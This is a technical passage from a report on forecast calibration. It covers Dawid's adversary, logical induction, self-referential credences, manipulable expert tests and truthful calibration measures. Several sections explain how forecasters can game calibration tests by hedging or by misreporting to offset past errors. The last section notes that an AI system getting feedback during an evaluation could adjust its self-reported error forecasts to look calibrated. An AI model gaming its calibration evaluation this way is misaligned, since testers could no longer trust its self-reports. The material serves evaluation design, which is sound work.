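Against Dawid's adversary, the forecasts of such a method approach 50% from both sides. They still fail the ordinary test, but an observer who can read forecasts only to a finite number of digits can't detect the failure. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, calls continuity and randomness two natural "cheats" for getting around Dawid's example. Vovk and Shafer use randomness, so their sceptic's rule may be discontinuous, but the forecast stays hidden until the outcome is known. Logical induction,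 a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, relies on continuous bets.

Continuity is a mild restriction on statistical tests. Vovk and colleagues report that the betting strategies behind several classical laws of probability are continuous, and they conjecture that the same holds for the strategies behind every natural result in the field. Continuity is more restrictive for people who act on forecasts, because many of them use a cutoff.

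The 2025 survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* argues that the method is practical because finding the zero takes only a binary search, and the forecaster can pass several tests at once by adding up the corresponding bets. For example, it can keep its smooth calibration error to order $\sqrt{T}$ and also get an average Brier score nearly as good as that of the best linear rule based on features of the question. This partly answers the complaint that such forecasters ignore the question, since one with suitable features could learn that it rarely gets 2 + 2 wrong. The survey concedes that no algorithm can guarantee in advance that the best linear rule is any good. It also says that calibration "doesn't mean much" beyond letting people read forecasts as probabilities.

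### Finer forecasts, or two at once

All these methods need precise forecasts. To halve the bound on its average distance, Almost-One-Step-Ahead needs four times as many rounds and a grid twice as fine. If it could forecast only multiples of 10%, it would alternate forever between 40% and 50% against Dawid's adversary, and its average distance would not go to zero.

A forecaster that randomizes still needs precise forecasts. V'yugin considers forecasters that draw each forecast at random from a finite set of values at least Δ apart. His adversary makes the answer right if the draw is more likely than not to be above 50%, and wrong otherwise. A checker compares forecasts with outcomes separately for forecasts above 50% and for all others. In at least one of these groups, the total gap between forecasts and outcomes, divided by the number of rounds played, keeps returning to at least about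 Δ/4, however long the game lasts. That is a quarter of a percentage point if the forecasts are whole percentages, and 2.5 points for a language model that states its confidence in steps of 10%.

Gupta and Ramdas keep the ordinary score but let the forecaster announce two neighbouring forecasts, such as 45% and 55%. The score uses whichever is closer to the outcome. This allows the cheating that is only hypothetical in Almost-One-Step-Ahead. The two forecasts have to be close together, since a forecaster that could always announce 0% and 100% would never be wrong.

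Gupta and Ramdas's deterministic forecaster uses m evenly spaced forecast values, 1/(2m), 3/(2m), and so on, and guarantees an average calibration error of at most 1/(2m) + m/T after T rounds. For ten values, the bound is 5% plus 10/T, or 6% after 1,000 rounds. Under the usual rules, even a randomized forecaster can't in general reduce the excess over 5% faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Gupta and Ramdas argue that a forecast of "30%, give or take a little" is almost as useful to a layperson as a single number. In betting terms, the forecaster quotes slightly different prices for buying and selling the same ticket. The calibration guarantee applies to a number that the user learns only after the outcome.

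### What a user with a sharp threshold loses

The user in the earlier example pays 30 cents to check an answer and a dollar for a missed mistake, and so checks whenever the forecast probability of a mistake is above 30%. An adversary that knows the forecast makes the answer right if the forecast is above 30% and wrong otherwise. A smoothly calibrated deterministic forecaster responds with forecasts ever closer to 30%, and in the long run about 30% of the answers are wrong. But the user checks every right answer and none of the wrong ones. The average cost per answer is 0.7 × 30 cents for checks plus 0.3 × 100 cents for missed mistakes, or 51 cents. Checking every answer or checking none would cost an average of 30 cents per answer.

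Under ordinary calibration, this regret of 21 cents would go to zero. Foster and Hart consider giving up ordinary calibration a small sacrifice for forecasts that still pass the smoothed test when leaked, because near the threshold it hardly matters whether the user checks. That is true if the chance of a mistake is close to 30% on both sides of the threshold, but against this adversary the chance is 100% on one side and 0% on the other.

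Foster and Hart also describe users who switch gradually, and these users are safe. Suppose the user checks with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 25% to 1 at 35%. This response is continuous, as the bound in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* requires. If the forecaster tailors its bets to this user, the user pays at most about 2 cents more per answer, averaged over 40,000 answers, than with the better of the two fixed policies. About 0.6 cents of this comes from switching gradually. A narrower range would reduce the 0.6 cents, but it would make the response steeper, and a forecaster that guarantees only smooth calibration would protect the user less.

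The user now decides at random whether to check an answer, and the adversary must not learn the decision before the outcome is settled. Otherwise, the adversary could again make only the unchecked answers wrong.

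## A reasoner asked about its own probabilities

An examiner who uses Dawid's rule has to work out the learner's forecast before settling the outcome. For some questions, the forecast determines the outcome without an examiner. Suppose someone asks a reasoner how probable this sentence is: "The probability I now assign to this sentence is below one half." The sentence is true if the reasoner answers 30%, and false if it answers 70% or exactly 50%. Dawid's rule would choose the same outcomes, so a deterministic forecaster that answers T such questions has a calibration error of at least T/2. Its squared error on each question is at least 0.25, and it reaches that minimum only by answering 50%.

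Giving 30% to a sentence that turns out true is not normally a mistake. But suppose a sentence is true exactly when a reasoner's own probability for it is below one half. If the reasoner knows this, and knows that its probability is 30%, it can deduce that the sentence is true and should therefore give it 100%, which would make the sentence false. The contradiction follows from three assumptions: the reasoner is coherent, it is certain of when the sentence is true, and it is correctly certain of its own probability for the sentence.

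### Believing that one's own beliefs are wrong

Philosophers use the term "anti-expert" for someone whose beliefs about a subject tend to be false. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish learning that one is unreliable from learning that one is anti-reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives an example of unreliability in which a doctor diagnoses an embolism and then realizes that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should become less confident and check her work. An anti-reliable learner that finds only 20% of its answers to true-or-false questions are right should instead start giving the opposite answers, 80% of which will be right if the pattern holds.

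In *Epistemic Self-Respect*, Christensen (2007) retells Egan and Elga's story of a geologist who concludes from Professor Z's record that Z is an anti-expert in geology, and then discovers that she is Z. She can't simply add this to her beliefs about geology, because her record is evidence that those beliefs are mistaken. She should change them, and once she does, she is no longer an anti-expert. Egan and Elga conclude that a rational agent must give a low probability to the claim that its current beliefs about a subject are generally inaccurate.

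They also prove bounds on how mistaken an agent can reasonably think it is. The Brier score gives a simple bound of this kind. If a coherent agent knows that its probability for a claim is $p$, it expects a squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25. It therefore can't expect to do worse than someone who gives every claim 50%. If it gives 90% to each of a hundred claims, it expects a Brier score of 0.09, and it can give a probability of at most 0.09/0.25, or 36%, to a score of 0.25 or more.

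The bound applies to a learner's probabilities rather than its answers, so a learner can coherently assign 80% probability to getting a ten-option question wrong, as long as it has no reason to think that the 80% is itself misleading.

The geologist's remedy fails for the self-referring sentence, because changing the probability you assign to it can change whether it is true. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, also questions the general claim, replying that real people are sometimes more rational if they regard themselves as anti-experts. This is plausible for people who can't give up a belief, since they can at least avoid acting on it.

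Christensen considers a related principle, which requires an agent to respect its own current probabilities:

$$P(A \mid P(A) = n) = n$$

For error forecasts, this means that if the learner supposes its error forecast for an answer is 20%, it gives that answer a 20% chance of being wrong. The principle holds for any coherent agent that is correctly certain of its own probabilities, because supposing something it is already certain of doesn't change those probabilities.

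Christensen rejects the principle because he doubts that this certainty is rational. Suppose psychologists tell him that he, like most people in his culture, probably gives himself about a one-in-10,000 chance of being the Messiah. Even supposing they are right, he should put the chance below one in a million, since millions of people would have the same credence. The same doubt applies to an ideally rational agent, because it would need evidence that its introspection never fails, and no evidence could justify complete certainty of that.

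Giving up this certainty also removes the contradiction in the self-referring sentence. A reasoner can coherently give the sentence a probability of 50% if it is evenly unsure whether its probability for the sentence is just below 50%.

### When calibration and coherence conflict

The philosopher Michael Caie used a similar sentence against an argument that rational agents must obey the laws of probability. Bas van Fraassen had derived those laws from the requirement that an agent's probabilities be "calibratable". If someone gives a 1/4 chance that a particular card is a diamond, the frequency of diamonds in a set containing only that card can't match, because it must be 0 or 1. But adding the other 51 cards, with the same probability for each, produces a set in which exactly a quarter are diamonds. On this view, an agent is irrational if it can be shown in advance that no such larger set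 exists.

Mahtani, in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains why this gives the wrong result for Annie, who is considering the sentence "Annie's credence in this sentence is not at least 0.5". Every sentence added to the set must be of the same kind and must get the same credence from Annie. If that credence is below 0.5, all of the sentences are true, and otherwise all are false. The frequency of true sentences is therefore 1 or 0 and never matches her credence. Annie counts as irrational whatever her credence is, which conflicts with the principle that people can be required to do only what they can do.

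Caie suggests that someone who wants to keep calibration as an aim should tell Annie to get as close as possible to the frequencies. In some cases this makes her incoherent. Suppose she gives credence $x$ to the sentence and $z$ to its negation, and we measure closeness by adding the squared gaps. The best choice is $x = 0.5$ and $z = 1$, where the squared gaps add up to 0.25 and her credences add up to 150%. If her credences have to add up to 100%, the best she can do is 0.5 for each, and the squared gaps add up to 0.5.

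Mahtani replies that the sentence in Annie's case is an epistemic blindspot, a consistent claim that a particular person cannot correctly believe. An onlooker who knows that Annie's credence is 30% can give the sentence a credence of 100% and be right. Mahtani therefore suggests asking whether a set of credences could be calibrated at all, not whether it could be calibrated if Annie held it. In a comment on her post, Caie agrees that this is the best way to save van Fraassen's argument. But he can't see why calibratability should matter unless it is a goal for the agent, and Annie can't reach that goal.

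The goal is for the learner itself to give good forecasts of its errors, because people rely on the forecasts it gives and aren't helped by better ones that someone else could have given.

### Probabilities as prices

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a reasoner that handles such sentences without knowing its own probabilities exactly. They designed it for uncertainty about logical facts, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because if the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a coherent agent must be at least as sure of it as of the axioms. Many error forecasts involve the same uncertainty, because whether a mathematical answer is right doesn't depend on chance.

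As in defensive forecasting, prices serve as probabilities. Each sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved sentences.

A trader is a rule that determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell from all prices up to and including today's. The number must vary continuously with the prices. A trader is efficient if a program can write down its rule for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit but its possible gains have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that is logically compatible with the sentences proved so far. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient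 trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day. A trader that buys one share a day risks a limited amount until the proof appears on the list. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can always produce one. On day $n$, their algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the first $n$ traders from a list of all efficient traders and combines them into a single fund, with limits on what each can lose and smaller weights for those further down the list.
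2. It searches for prices at which the fund would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences are true. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

The fund's total gain therefore never exceeds a dollar. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the fund would also gain without limit, because the other traders' combined losses are limited. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

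### Calibration and self-knowledge

The first calibration theorem applies to any list of sentences that a program can generate efficiently and that deduction will eventually prove or refute. Suppose the reasoner gives infinitely many sentences on the list a probability between 75% and 85% on their day. If the share of these sentences that are true converges, its limit is in that range. If the share doesn't converge, it still keeps returning arbitrarily close to the range.

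The second case is a weak guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on whether a remote digit of π is even. A reasoner that can't compute the digits should give each sentence 50%. But each group, once complete, makes up about 90% of all sentences so far, so the share of true ones swings back and forth forever. The reasoner looks calibrated only on the rare days when the share crosses 50%.

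Prompt feedback solves this problem: if the outcome of each selected forecast can be computed before the next selected forecast is made, the average gap between price and truth goes to zero. The selection may depend on the prices, but only continuously. As with Foster and Vohra's randomized forecaster, the guarantee at every late date depends on seeing earlier outcomes in time.

Other theorems concern what the reasoner believes about its own probabilities. One covers a series of statements, each saying that the reasoner's probability for some other sentence on day $n$ is between 60% and 70%. The reasoner's confidence in these statements approaches 100% when that probability is inside the range by more than a small margin, and 0% when it is outside by more than the margin. The margin can shrink to zero at any rate that a program can compute efficiently, but the theorem gives no guarantee for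 probabilities within the margin of 60% or 70%. Christensen discusses a similar limit for people, who can't tell a credence of 0.2 from one of 0.2000000001.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. In the long run, its probability for a sentence today equals the probability it expects to have later. Supposing it will later give a sentence more than 95%, it gives that sentence roughly 95% or more today. These results resemble van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which requires people to defer to their own future credences. Critics of the betting arguments for Reflection object that these arguments assume agents are certain of their own credences. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, find that the dispute depends on whether agents without this certainty are known to act reliably on their credences.

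Self-trust has an exception for sentences about their own future probability. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if the reasoner's probability for it tomorrow is below 50%. If the reasoner assumes that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 50%, it gives the sentence a very low probability, because the assumption makes the sentence false. If it assumes only that tomorrow's probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives the sentence a probability of about 50%.

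### Why no trader can profit from the wobble

In one series of sentences, the sentence for day $n$ is true exactly when its own price $p_n$ that day is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices approach 50 cents. If the price were below 49 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days and gain more than 51 cents a share. If it were above 51 cents infinitely often, a trader could gain by selling. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the prices approach 80 cents.

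The price never becomes exactly right, since every sentence is either true or false. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise, like Vovk and Shafer's sceptic, would gain about 50 cents a share every day. The definition of a trader excludes this strategy because it switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. A permitted trader could buy a full share at 49 cents and steadily less as the price rises, reaching zero at 50 cents. At 49.99 cents, it would buy only 0.01 shares and gain half a cent.

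A trader could try to keep up by making its rule steeper every day, so that it buys a full share once the price is $\delta_n$ below one half. The calibration theorem shows why this doesn't work. Every sentence with a price between 40% and 50% is true, so the share of true sentences in that range is always 100%. The theorem allows this only if such prices carry a finite total weight, where the weight rises from 0 at 50% to 1 at a distance of $\delta_n$ below it:

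$$\sum_{n} \min\left(1, \; \frac{\max\left(0, \tfrac{1}{2} - p_n\right)}{\delta_n}\right) < \infty$$

This total is also the number of shares the trader buys over the infinite game, so its profit is finite. The result holds for every sequence of margins that a program can compute efficiently, including $\delta_n = 2^{-n}$. The same argument works for prices above 50%.

A trader that ignores the price and buys one share every day can't exploit the market either. It pays about 50 cents a share, and the fraction of sentences that are true keeps returning to one half. To gain more, a trader would have to predict whether the price will be above or below 50 cents, and no efficient trader can do this well enough to gain without limit.

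These prices still fail the ordinary calibration test, as any deterministic forecasts must against Dawid's rule.

### Is calibration a requirement of rationality?

Logical inductors change their probabilities by thinking longer as well as by learning new facts. Bayes' rule requires each change to come from observing something with certainty, but Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism also allows changes without such an observation. If Bayes' rule is optional, other constraints have to distinguish reasonable changes of mind from arbitrary ones. One proposal is to require calibration, on the grounds that someone could make money by betting against an agent that stays miscalibrated.

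Coherence doesn't ensure calibration. Suppose a learner is certain that its answers are wrong independently of one another, with a fixed chance of either 20% or 80%, and at first considers the two equally likely. It then gets 1 answer wrong, 5 right, 25 wrong, 125 right, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. Each long run eventually convinces it of the opposite possibility from the run before. Among the answers it thought had about a 20% chance of being wrong, the share that were wrong keeps swinging between about 4% and 50%.

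A bettor can exploit this learner by always betting that the last outcome will repeat. The bettor loses at most a dollar each time a run ends and gains at least about 20 cents in each of the other rounds. Since the runs keep getting longer, the bettor can win without limit while risking only a limited loss.

The objection is that traditional betting arguments require a guaranteed loss, against a bettor who may know the agent's probabilities but not the outcomes. Here the bettor profits only if the runs continue, and the learner gives that almost no probability. If the learner knew that it would stay miscalibrated in a particular way, it would have reason to change its forecasts now. But Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster with feedback is certain that it won't stay miscalibrated.

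Logical induction avoids this problem by changing what counts as exploitation. A bettor exploits the reasoner if its gains turn out to be unlimited and its losses limited, even if it couldn't be certain of a profit in advance. Calibration follows only for those who accept this stricter standard. The argument gives a reason to want calibration, but it doesn't show that every miscalibrated agent contradicts itself.

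### What the theorems leave out

All of these theorems concern the long run. A logical inductor can give absurd probabilities for any finite number of days, and no program can compute in general how long it will take to improve. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's probability stays within that margin of 100% if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a margin that the probability misses after the computed day. One of the searches would always succeed, because the probability of an unprovable sentence settles below 100%. But no program can decide provability for every sentence in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs.

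So there is no counterpart to Hart's 1,000 rounds for an average error of 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and it uses computing resources inefficiently.

A reasoner that trusts itself also need not trust every other good reasoner. Two logical inductors can disagree forever about a sentence that deduction never proves or disproves, even if one has run for much longer.

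The self-trust theorem concerns the probabilities that the algorithm defines, not the numbers a particular computer will display tomorrow. A hardware fault or an intruder could change those numbers, and the theorem gives no reason to trust the result. Christensen's example against Reflection is similar. If someone expects a drug to make them confident tomorrow that they can fly, they shouldn't become more confident of it today.

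## The forecaster who knows nothing and passes the test

A bad calibration record can discredit a forecaster. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. A good record proves much less, because a forecaster who hedges can earn one without knowing anything about the outcomes.

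Could a better test tell such a forecaster from an expert? The tester wants anyone who states the true probability in every round to pass with high probability, say 95%, whatever the process is. She also wants anyone who knows nothing about the process to fail, even if they know the test and randomize their forecasts. She can't assume much about the process. If she knew that every answer had the same chance of being wrong, she could estimate that chance from the data and wouldn't need the forecaster.

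Some tests are very easy to fool. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider a tester who compares the average forecast with the overall share of mistakes. An ignorant forecaster can pass by saying 100% whenever the number of mistakes so far exceeds the sum of the forecasts, 0% whenever it falls short, and 50% when the two are equal. These two totals then never differ by more than one half.

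Adding checks makes the test stricter. If two right answers and two wrong ones alternate forever, a constant forecast of 50% matches the average over all rounds, and over the odd and even rounds separately, but a tester who looks only at rounds after two right answers will find a mistake every time. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra nevertheless proved that a single randomized method lets an ignorant forecaster pass every check of this kind that a computer program can carry out.

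### Why a test that passes the truth also passes ignorance

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proved that no test can have both properties if the tester must decide after a fixed number of rounds, using only the forecasts and outcomes.

A test with a single round shows why an ignorant forecaster can pass. If the true chance of a mistake is 30%, a forecaster who says so must pass at least 95% of the time. The tester therefore can't reject a 30% forecast after either outcome, since each has more than a 5% chance. She can reject a forecast only if it is 5% or less and a mistake follows, or 95% or more and a right answer follows. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by saying 50%, whatever the outcome.

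For longer tests, the argument is Hart's minimax proof with a general test in place of the calibration error:

1. The adversary picks a sequence of outcomes, possibly by lottery. Any such lottery is a probability distribution P over sequences.
2. A forecaster that knew P could announce the true probability in every round. It would then pass with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tester's permitted rate of false rejections, because the test passes the truth.
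3. The forecaster thus has a good reply to every lottery. By the minimax theorem, it also has a single lottery ζ over forecasting rules that works against every sequence:

$$\max_{\zeta} \min_{s} \Pr_{f \sim \zeta}(f \text{ passes on } s) \;=\; \min_{P} \max_{f} \Pr_{s \sim P}(f \text{ passes on } s) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon$$

Because the test must pass forecasts from every true process, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it too. Sandroni used Ky Fan's version of the minimax theorem because forecasts can take infinitely many values. Olszewski and Sandroni instead limit the forecaster to finitely many values in each round, which lowers its chance of passing by an arbitrarily small amount. Their theorem also covers tests without a deadline, in which the tester may reject at any time but never has to declare a pass. Shmaya extended the result to all Borel tests, which include practically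 any rule a tester would write down.

These theorems cover tests that look much harder than calibration. For example, a tester might check whether the outcomes would have been more likely if every forecast up to 50% had been 10 points higher and every other forecast 10 points lower. An informed forecaster easily passes this test in the long run, and an ignorant one can also pass it with probability arbitrarily close to one.

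### What it costs to catch an ignorant forecaster

The theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test, has unlimited computing power and announces one forecast at a time. They also assume that the tester judges a single forecaster and rules out no process in advance. Dropping any of these assumptions can help the tester, but doing so has drawbacks.

Secrecy helps only if the forecaster can't guess the odds of each test being chosen. A tester who picks among several good tests by a known lottery is in effect using one good test, so the theorem applies. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a two-round example where real secrecy helps. The tester picks one of the four possible histories and rejects the forecaster if that history occurs and the forecaster gave it a probability below 5/8. A forecaster who knows the tester's choice gives that history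 5/8 and never fails. One who doesn't know can give 5/8 to only one of the four, so for some choice, its chance of passing is at most 1/4 if the chosen history occurs. But this tester may also reject a forecaster who reports the true probabilities up to 5/8 of the time.

Before the first round, the tester can demand a complete theory, meaning a forecast for every possible history. For 20 rounds that means 1,048,575 forecasts, only 20 of which will be compared with an outcome. She can then reject a theory partly because of its forecasts for histories that never happened.

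Dekel and Feinberg (2005) build such a test in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, using meagre sets, the topologically negligible sets in Belot's theorem. Every theory gives probability one to some meagre set of sequences, and the tester passes the theory if the actual sequence lies in the set chosen for it. Using meagre sets doesn't by itself stop a forecaster from passing by picking its theory at random. The sequences on which a theory is calibrated also form a meagre set with probability one under the theory, yet randomized forecasters pass calibration tests.

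Dekel and Feinberg therefore add a Lusin set, an uncountable set of sequences with no uncountable meagre subset. When the observed sequence is in this set, the tester rejects every theory that gives that sequence zero probability. This doesn't lower an informed forecaster's chance of passing, because it removes only countably many sequences from those on which the forecaster would pass, each with probability zero. An ignorant forecaster's lottery over theories averages out to a single distribution, which can give positive probability to only countably many sequences. The forecaster is certain to fail on every other sequence in the Lusin set.

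Those sequences form a set that isn't meagre, which is a weaker condition than containing topologically most sequences. The proof also needs the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs, without this assumption, a test that an ignorant forecaster fails on topologically most sequences.

Even these tests give the tester limited protection. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni prove that, whatever the test, an ignorant forecaster can with high probability survive any number of rounds it fixes in advance. For any one distribution over sequences, the forecaster can also randomize its forecasts so that it will probably pass on every sequence outside a set whose probability under that distribution is as small as the forecaster likes. Unlimited data therefore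 helps a tester who cares about topologically typical sequences, but may not help one who expects the outcomes to follow a particular distribution.

**Ruling out theories in advance.** Suppose the tester allows only two theories, that every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong or that every answer has an 80% chance. A hundred answers will almost certainly show which theory is right, and an ignorant forecaster can do little better than guess. But the tester also rejects a forecaster who correctly says 50%. Restrictions don't always help. If the tester allows every process in which the order of outcomes doesn't matter, an ignorant forecaster can delay rejection as before, because mixtures of such processes are also allowed.

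Foster and Vohra describe a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast its rival makes. Learner A from the first example in this report forecasts a 20% chance of error for half its answers and 60% for the rest, and both forecasts match the actual error rates. A rival that forecasts 40% for all of A's answers is calibrated on its own. But it fails this test because, where A forecasts 20%, the rival's 40% is twice the actual error rate. A passes because the rival's constant forecast doesn't divide A's groups any further.

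This comparison needs at least one informed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if neither forecaster knows the truth, both can pass comparative tests without coordinating. An ignorant forecaster also must not know how its rival forecasts, since the comparison would then be another test it knows in advance.

**Limiting computing power.** Fortnow and Vohra's *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009) describes a test that takes time proportional to the number of rounds, but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving hard computational problems. In one version, the tester reads the outcomes as a number followed by a list of its factors, such as 8,633 followed by 89 and 97. She multiplies the factors and fails the forecaster if the product is right but the forecaster gave those factors a low probability. An informed forecaster rarely fails, because it gives the factors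 a low probability only when they are unlikely to appear. An ignorant forecaster must find the factors itself, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient program can do this for very large numbers.

The test therefore rests on an unproved belief, and it detects ignorance only when the outcomes encode such problems. Calibration tests still fail to detect ignorance when the forecaster's computing power is limited. *Expressible inspections* (2013) points out that, for each calibration test, researchers have found a forecaster that passes in polynomial time.

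### Calibeating

Proper scoring rules have no pass mark. A Brier score of 0.24 is excellent if a fair coin decides the outcomes but poor if they alternate, and a tester who doesn't know the process can't tell which is true. Foster and Vohra recommend using such rules to compare forecasters instead. However, an outsider can fix the calibration part of the score.

A forecaster with real knowledge could become calibrated by hedging, but it would have to ignore what it knows. Foster and Hart show how to gain calibration without discarding that knowledge. A second forecaster sees each original forecast, looks up the earlier rounds with the same forecast, and announces the share of mistakes in those rounds. Foster and Hart call this calibeating because the second forecaster's Brier score beats the original forecaster's by the calibration component of the original score, up to an amount that vanishes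 in the long run.

Suppose a learner's answers alternate between wrong and right, and it forecasts a 75% chance of error before each wrong answer and 25% before each right one. Its forecasts separate the wrong answers from the right ones perfectly, but they are poorly calibrated because the actual error rates are 100% and 0%. Its Brier score is 0.0625.

| Round | Outcome | Learner's forecast | Earlier rounds with that forecast | Corrected forecast |
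|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 75% | none | 50% |
| 2 | right | 25% | none | 50% |
| 3 | wrong | 75% | 1 of 1 wrong | 100% |
| 4 | right | 25% | 0 of 1 wrong | 0% |

The corrected forecasts are perfect from round 3 on. The two initial guesses each add 0.25 to the total squared error, so the corrected Brier score is 0.125 after four rounds, worse than the learner's own. It equals the learner's after eight rounds and falls to 0.005 after a hundred.

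The guarantee comes from an identity about running averages. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the outcomes in one group, and $\bar y_i$ the average of the first $i$. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \bar y_{i-1})^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \bar y_n)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i}\,(y_i - \bar y_{i-1})^2 \le 1 + \ln n$$

The left side is the extra squared error from using the running average instead of the best single label in hindsight. With $k$ different forecasts and $T$ rounds, the corrected Brier score therefore exceeds the sorting part of the original score by at most $k(1 + \ln T)/T$. Learner C, which sorted its answers as A did but labelled the groups badly, had a Brier score of 0.25 and a sorting part of 0.20. If it continued like this for 1,000 rounds, the correction would lower its score to at most 0.216.

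The bound holds for every sequence, even if an adversary sees the corrected forecast before choosing the outcome. The original forecasts don't have to be numbers, so the procedure can also turn a learner's "fairly sure" and "just guessing" into probabilities. The corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated, because the procedure is deterministic and Dawid's adversary can defeat it. Foster and Hart also give a randomized version that is calibrated and still beats the original forecasts by the calibration part of their score.

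Someone who knows nothing about the subject can thus correct the probabilities an expert assigns, but can't separate the more likely events from the less likely ones as the expert does. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge experts by the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

### When honest forecasts score worse

A tester who rewards low calibration error may also tempt an informed forecaster to misreport what it knows. When the outcomes are fair coin tosses, the forecaster can lower even its smoothed scores by moving its forecasts away from 50% to offset past errors, and Qiao and Zheng show that small moves are enough.

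In a game of a million rounds, the forecaster predicts 50% for the first half. If there have then been 350 more mistakes than it predicted, it switches to 50.2%, which removes the surplus in about 175,000 rounds and adds less than 1 to the smoothed score. It then returns to 50% for half of the remaining rounds and repeats the procedure. An honest forecaster would finish with an average error of about 400.

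*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if honest forecasting comes close to the lowest expected penalty any forecaster could achieve. The paper shows that the usual calibration measures all fall far short of this. In its simplest example, rounds come in blocks of three. For a learner, each block could be a question it has an even chance of getting wrong, then one it is sure to get right, then one it is sure to get wrong.

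In each block, an honest learner forecasts a 50% chance of a mistake on the answer it is unsure about, 0% on the one it knows is right and 100% on the one it knows is wrong. Over 100 blocks, the number of mistakes on the uncertain questions differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so its expected calibration error is about 4. A strategic learner also starts each block with 50%. If that first answer is wrong, it forecasts 50% again on the answer it knows is right, and if the first answer is right, it does so on the answer it knows is wrong. Every block then adds one mistake and one right answer to the 50% group, so the calibration error is exactly zero. The strategic learner's forecasts are worse, however, and its Brier score is 0.167, double the honest learner's 0.083.

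Haghtalab and colleagues remove most of this incentive with the subsampled smooth calibration error. The tester includes each round with probability one half and computes the smooth calibration error on the included rounds. The score is the average over all possible selections. A forecaster can't reliably cancel an old error with a new one if it doesn't know whether either will count.

In the example, the two learners now have the same expected score, about 2.8 over 100 blocks. The honest learner has a gap of one half whenever the tester includes the uncertain question, and the strategic learner has the same gap whenever the tester includes exactly one of the two 50% forecasts. Each of these happens half the time.

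In general, honest forecasting is optimal under this measure up to a constant factor, and a deterministic forecaster can keep the score to order $\sqrt{T}$ against any adversary. Proper scoring rules are exactly truthful, but Haghtalab and colleagues want a measure whose average goes to zero when forecasts are correct. The average Brier score stays above zero when outcomes are random, even if the forecasts are correct.

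### Reading a calibration chart of an AI system

A calibration chart of an AI system's self-reports plots each forecast chance of error against the share of answers with that forecast that were wrong. If all the points lie on the diagonal, the forecasts match the actual error rates. The system may still be bad at its task, since one that gets every answer wrong and always forecasts a 100% chance of error has a perfect chart.

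How well the system can tell its good answers from its bad ones depends on how many answers each point on its chart represents. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, their variance equals the resolution, the gain from sorting, which is 0.04 for learner A. A system with 98% of its forecasts at 40% and 1% each at 20% and 60% has a resolution of only 0.0008, even though its chart can show points on the diagonal at 20% and 60%.

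If a system gets feedback during the test, even widely varying forecasts don't prove that it has assessed its answers. Suppose it gets 80% of 500 hard questions wrong, and then 10% of 500 easy ones. A program that only reports the error rate over the last 50 answers will mostly forecast about 80% in the first half and 10% in the second, without reading the questions. Shuffling the questions would remove this advantage. Withholding the results until the end would also prevent the system from hedging or adjusting its forecasts to offset past errors.

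Under those conditions a good chart is better evidence, but the knowledge may still come from outside the system. A developer who has the results of similar questions can relabel the system's forecasts before the test, much as calibeating does. The forecasts might also reflect only that the system does worse in chemistry than in history. A tester can check for this by comparing the system with a simple forecaster that gives the average error rate for each topic. If the system's forecasts vary within a topic and still match the error frequencies there, they contain information about its answers beyond their topic.

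## Forecasts that change what they predict

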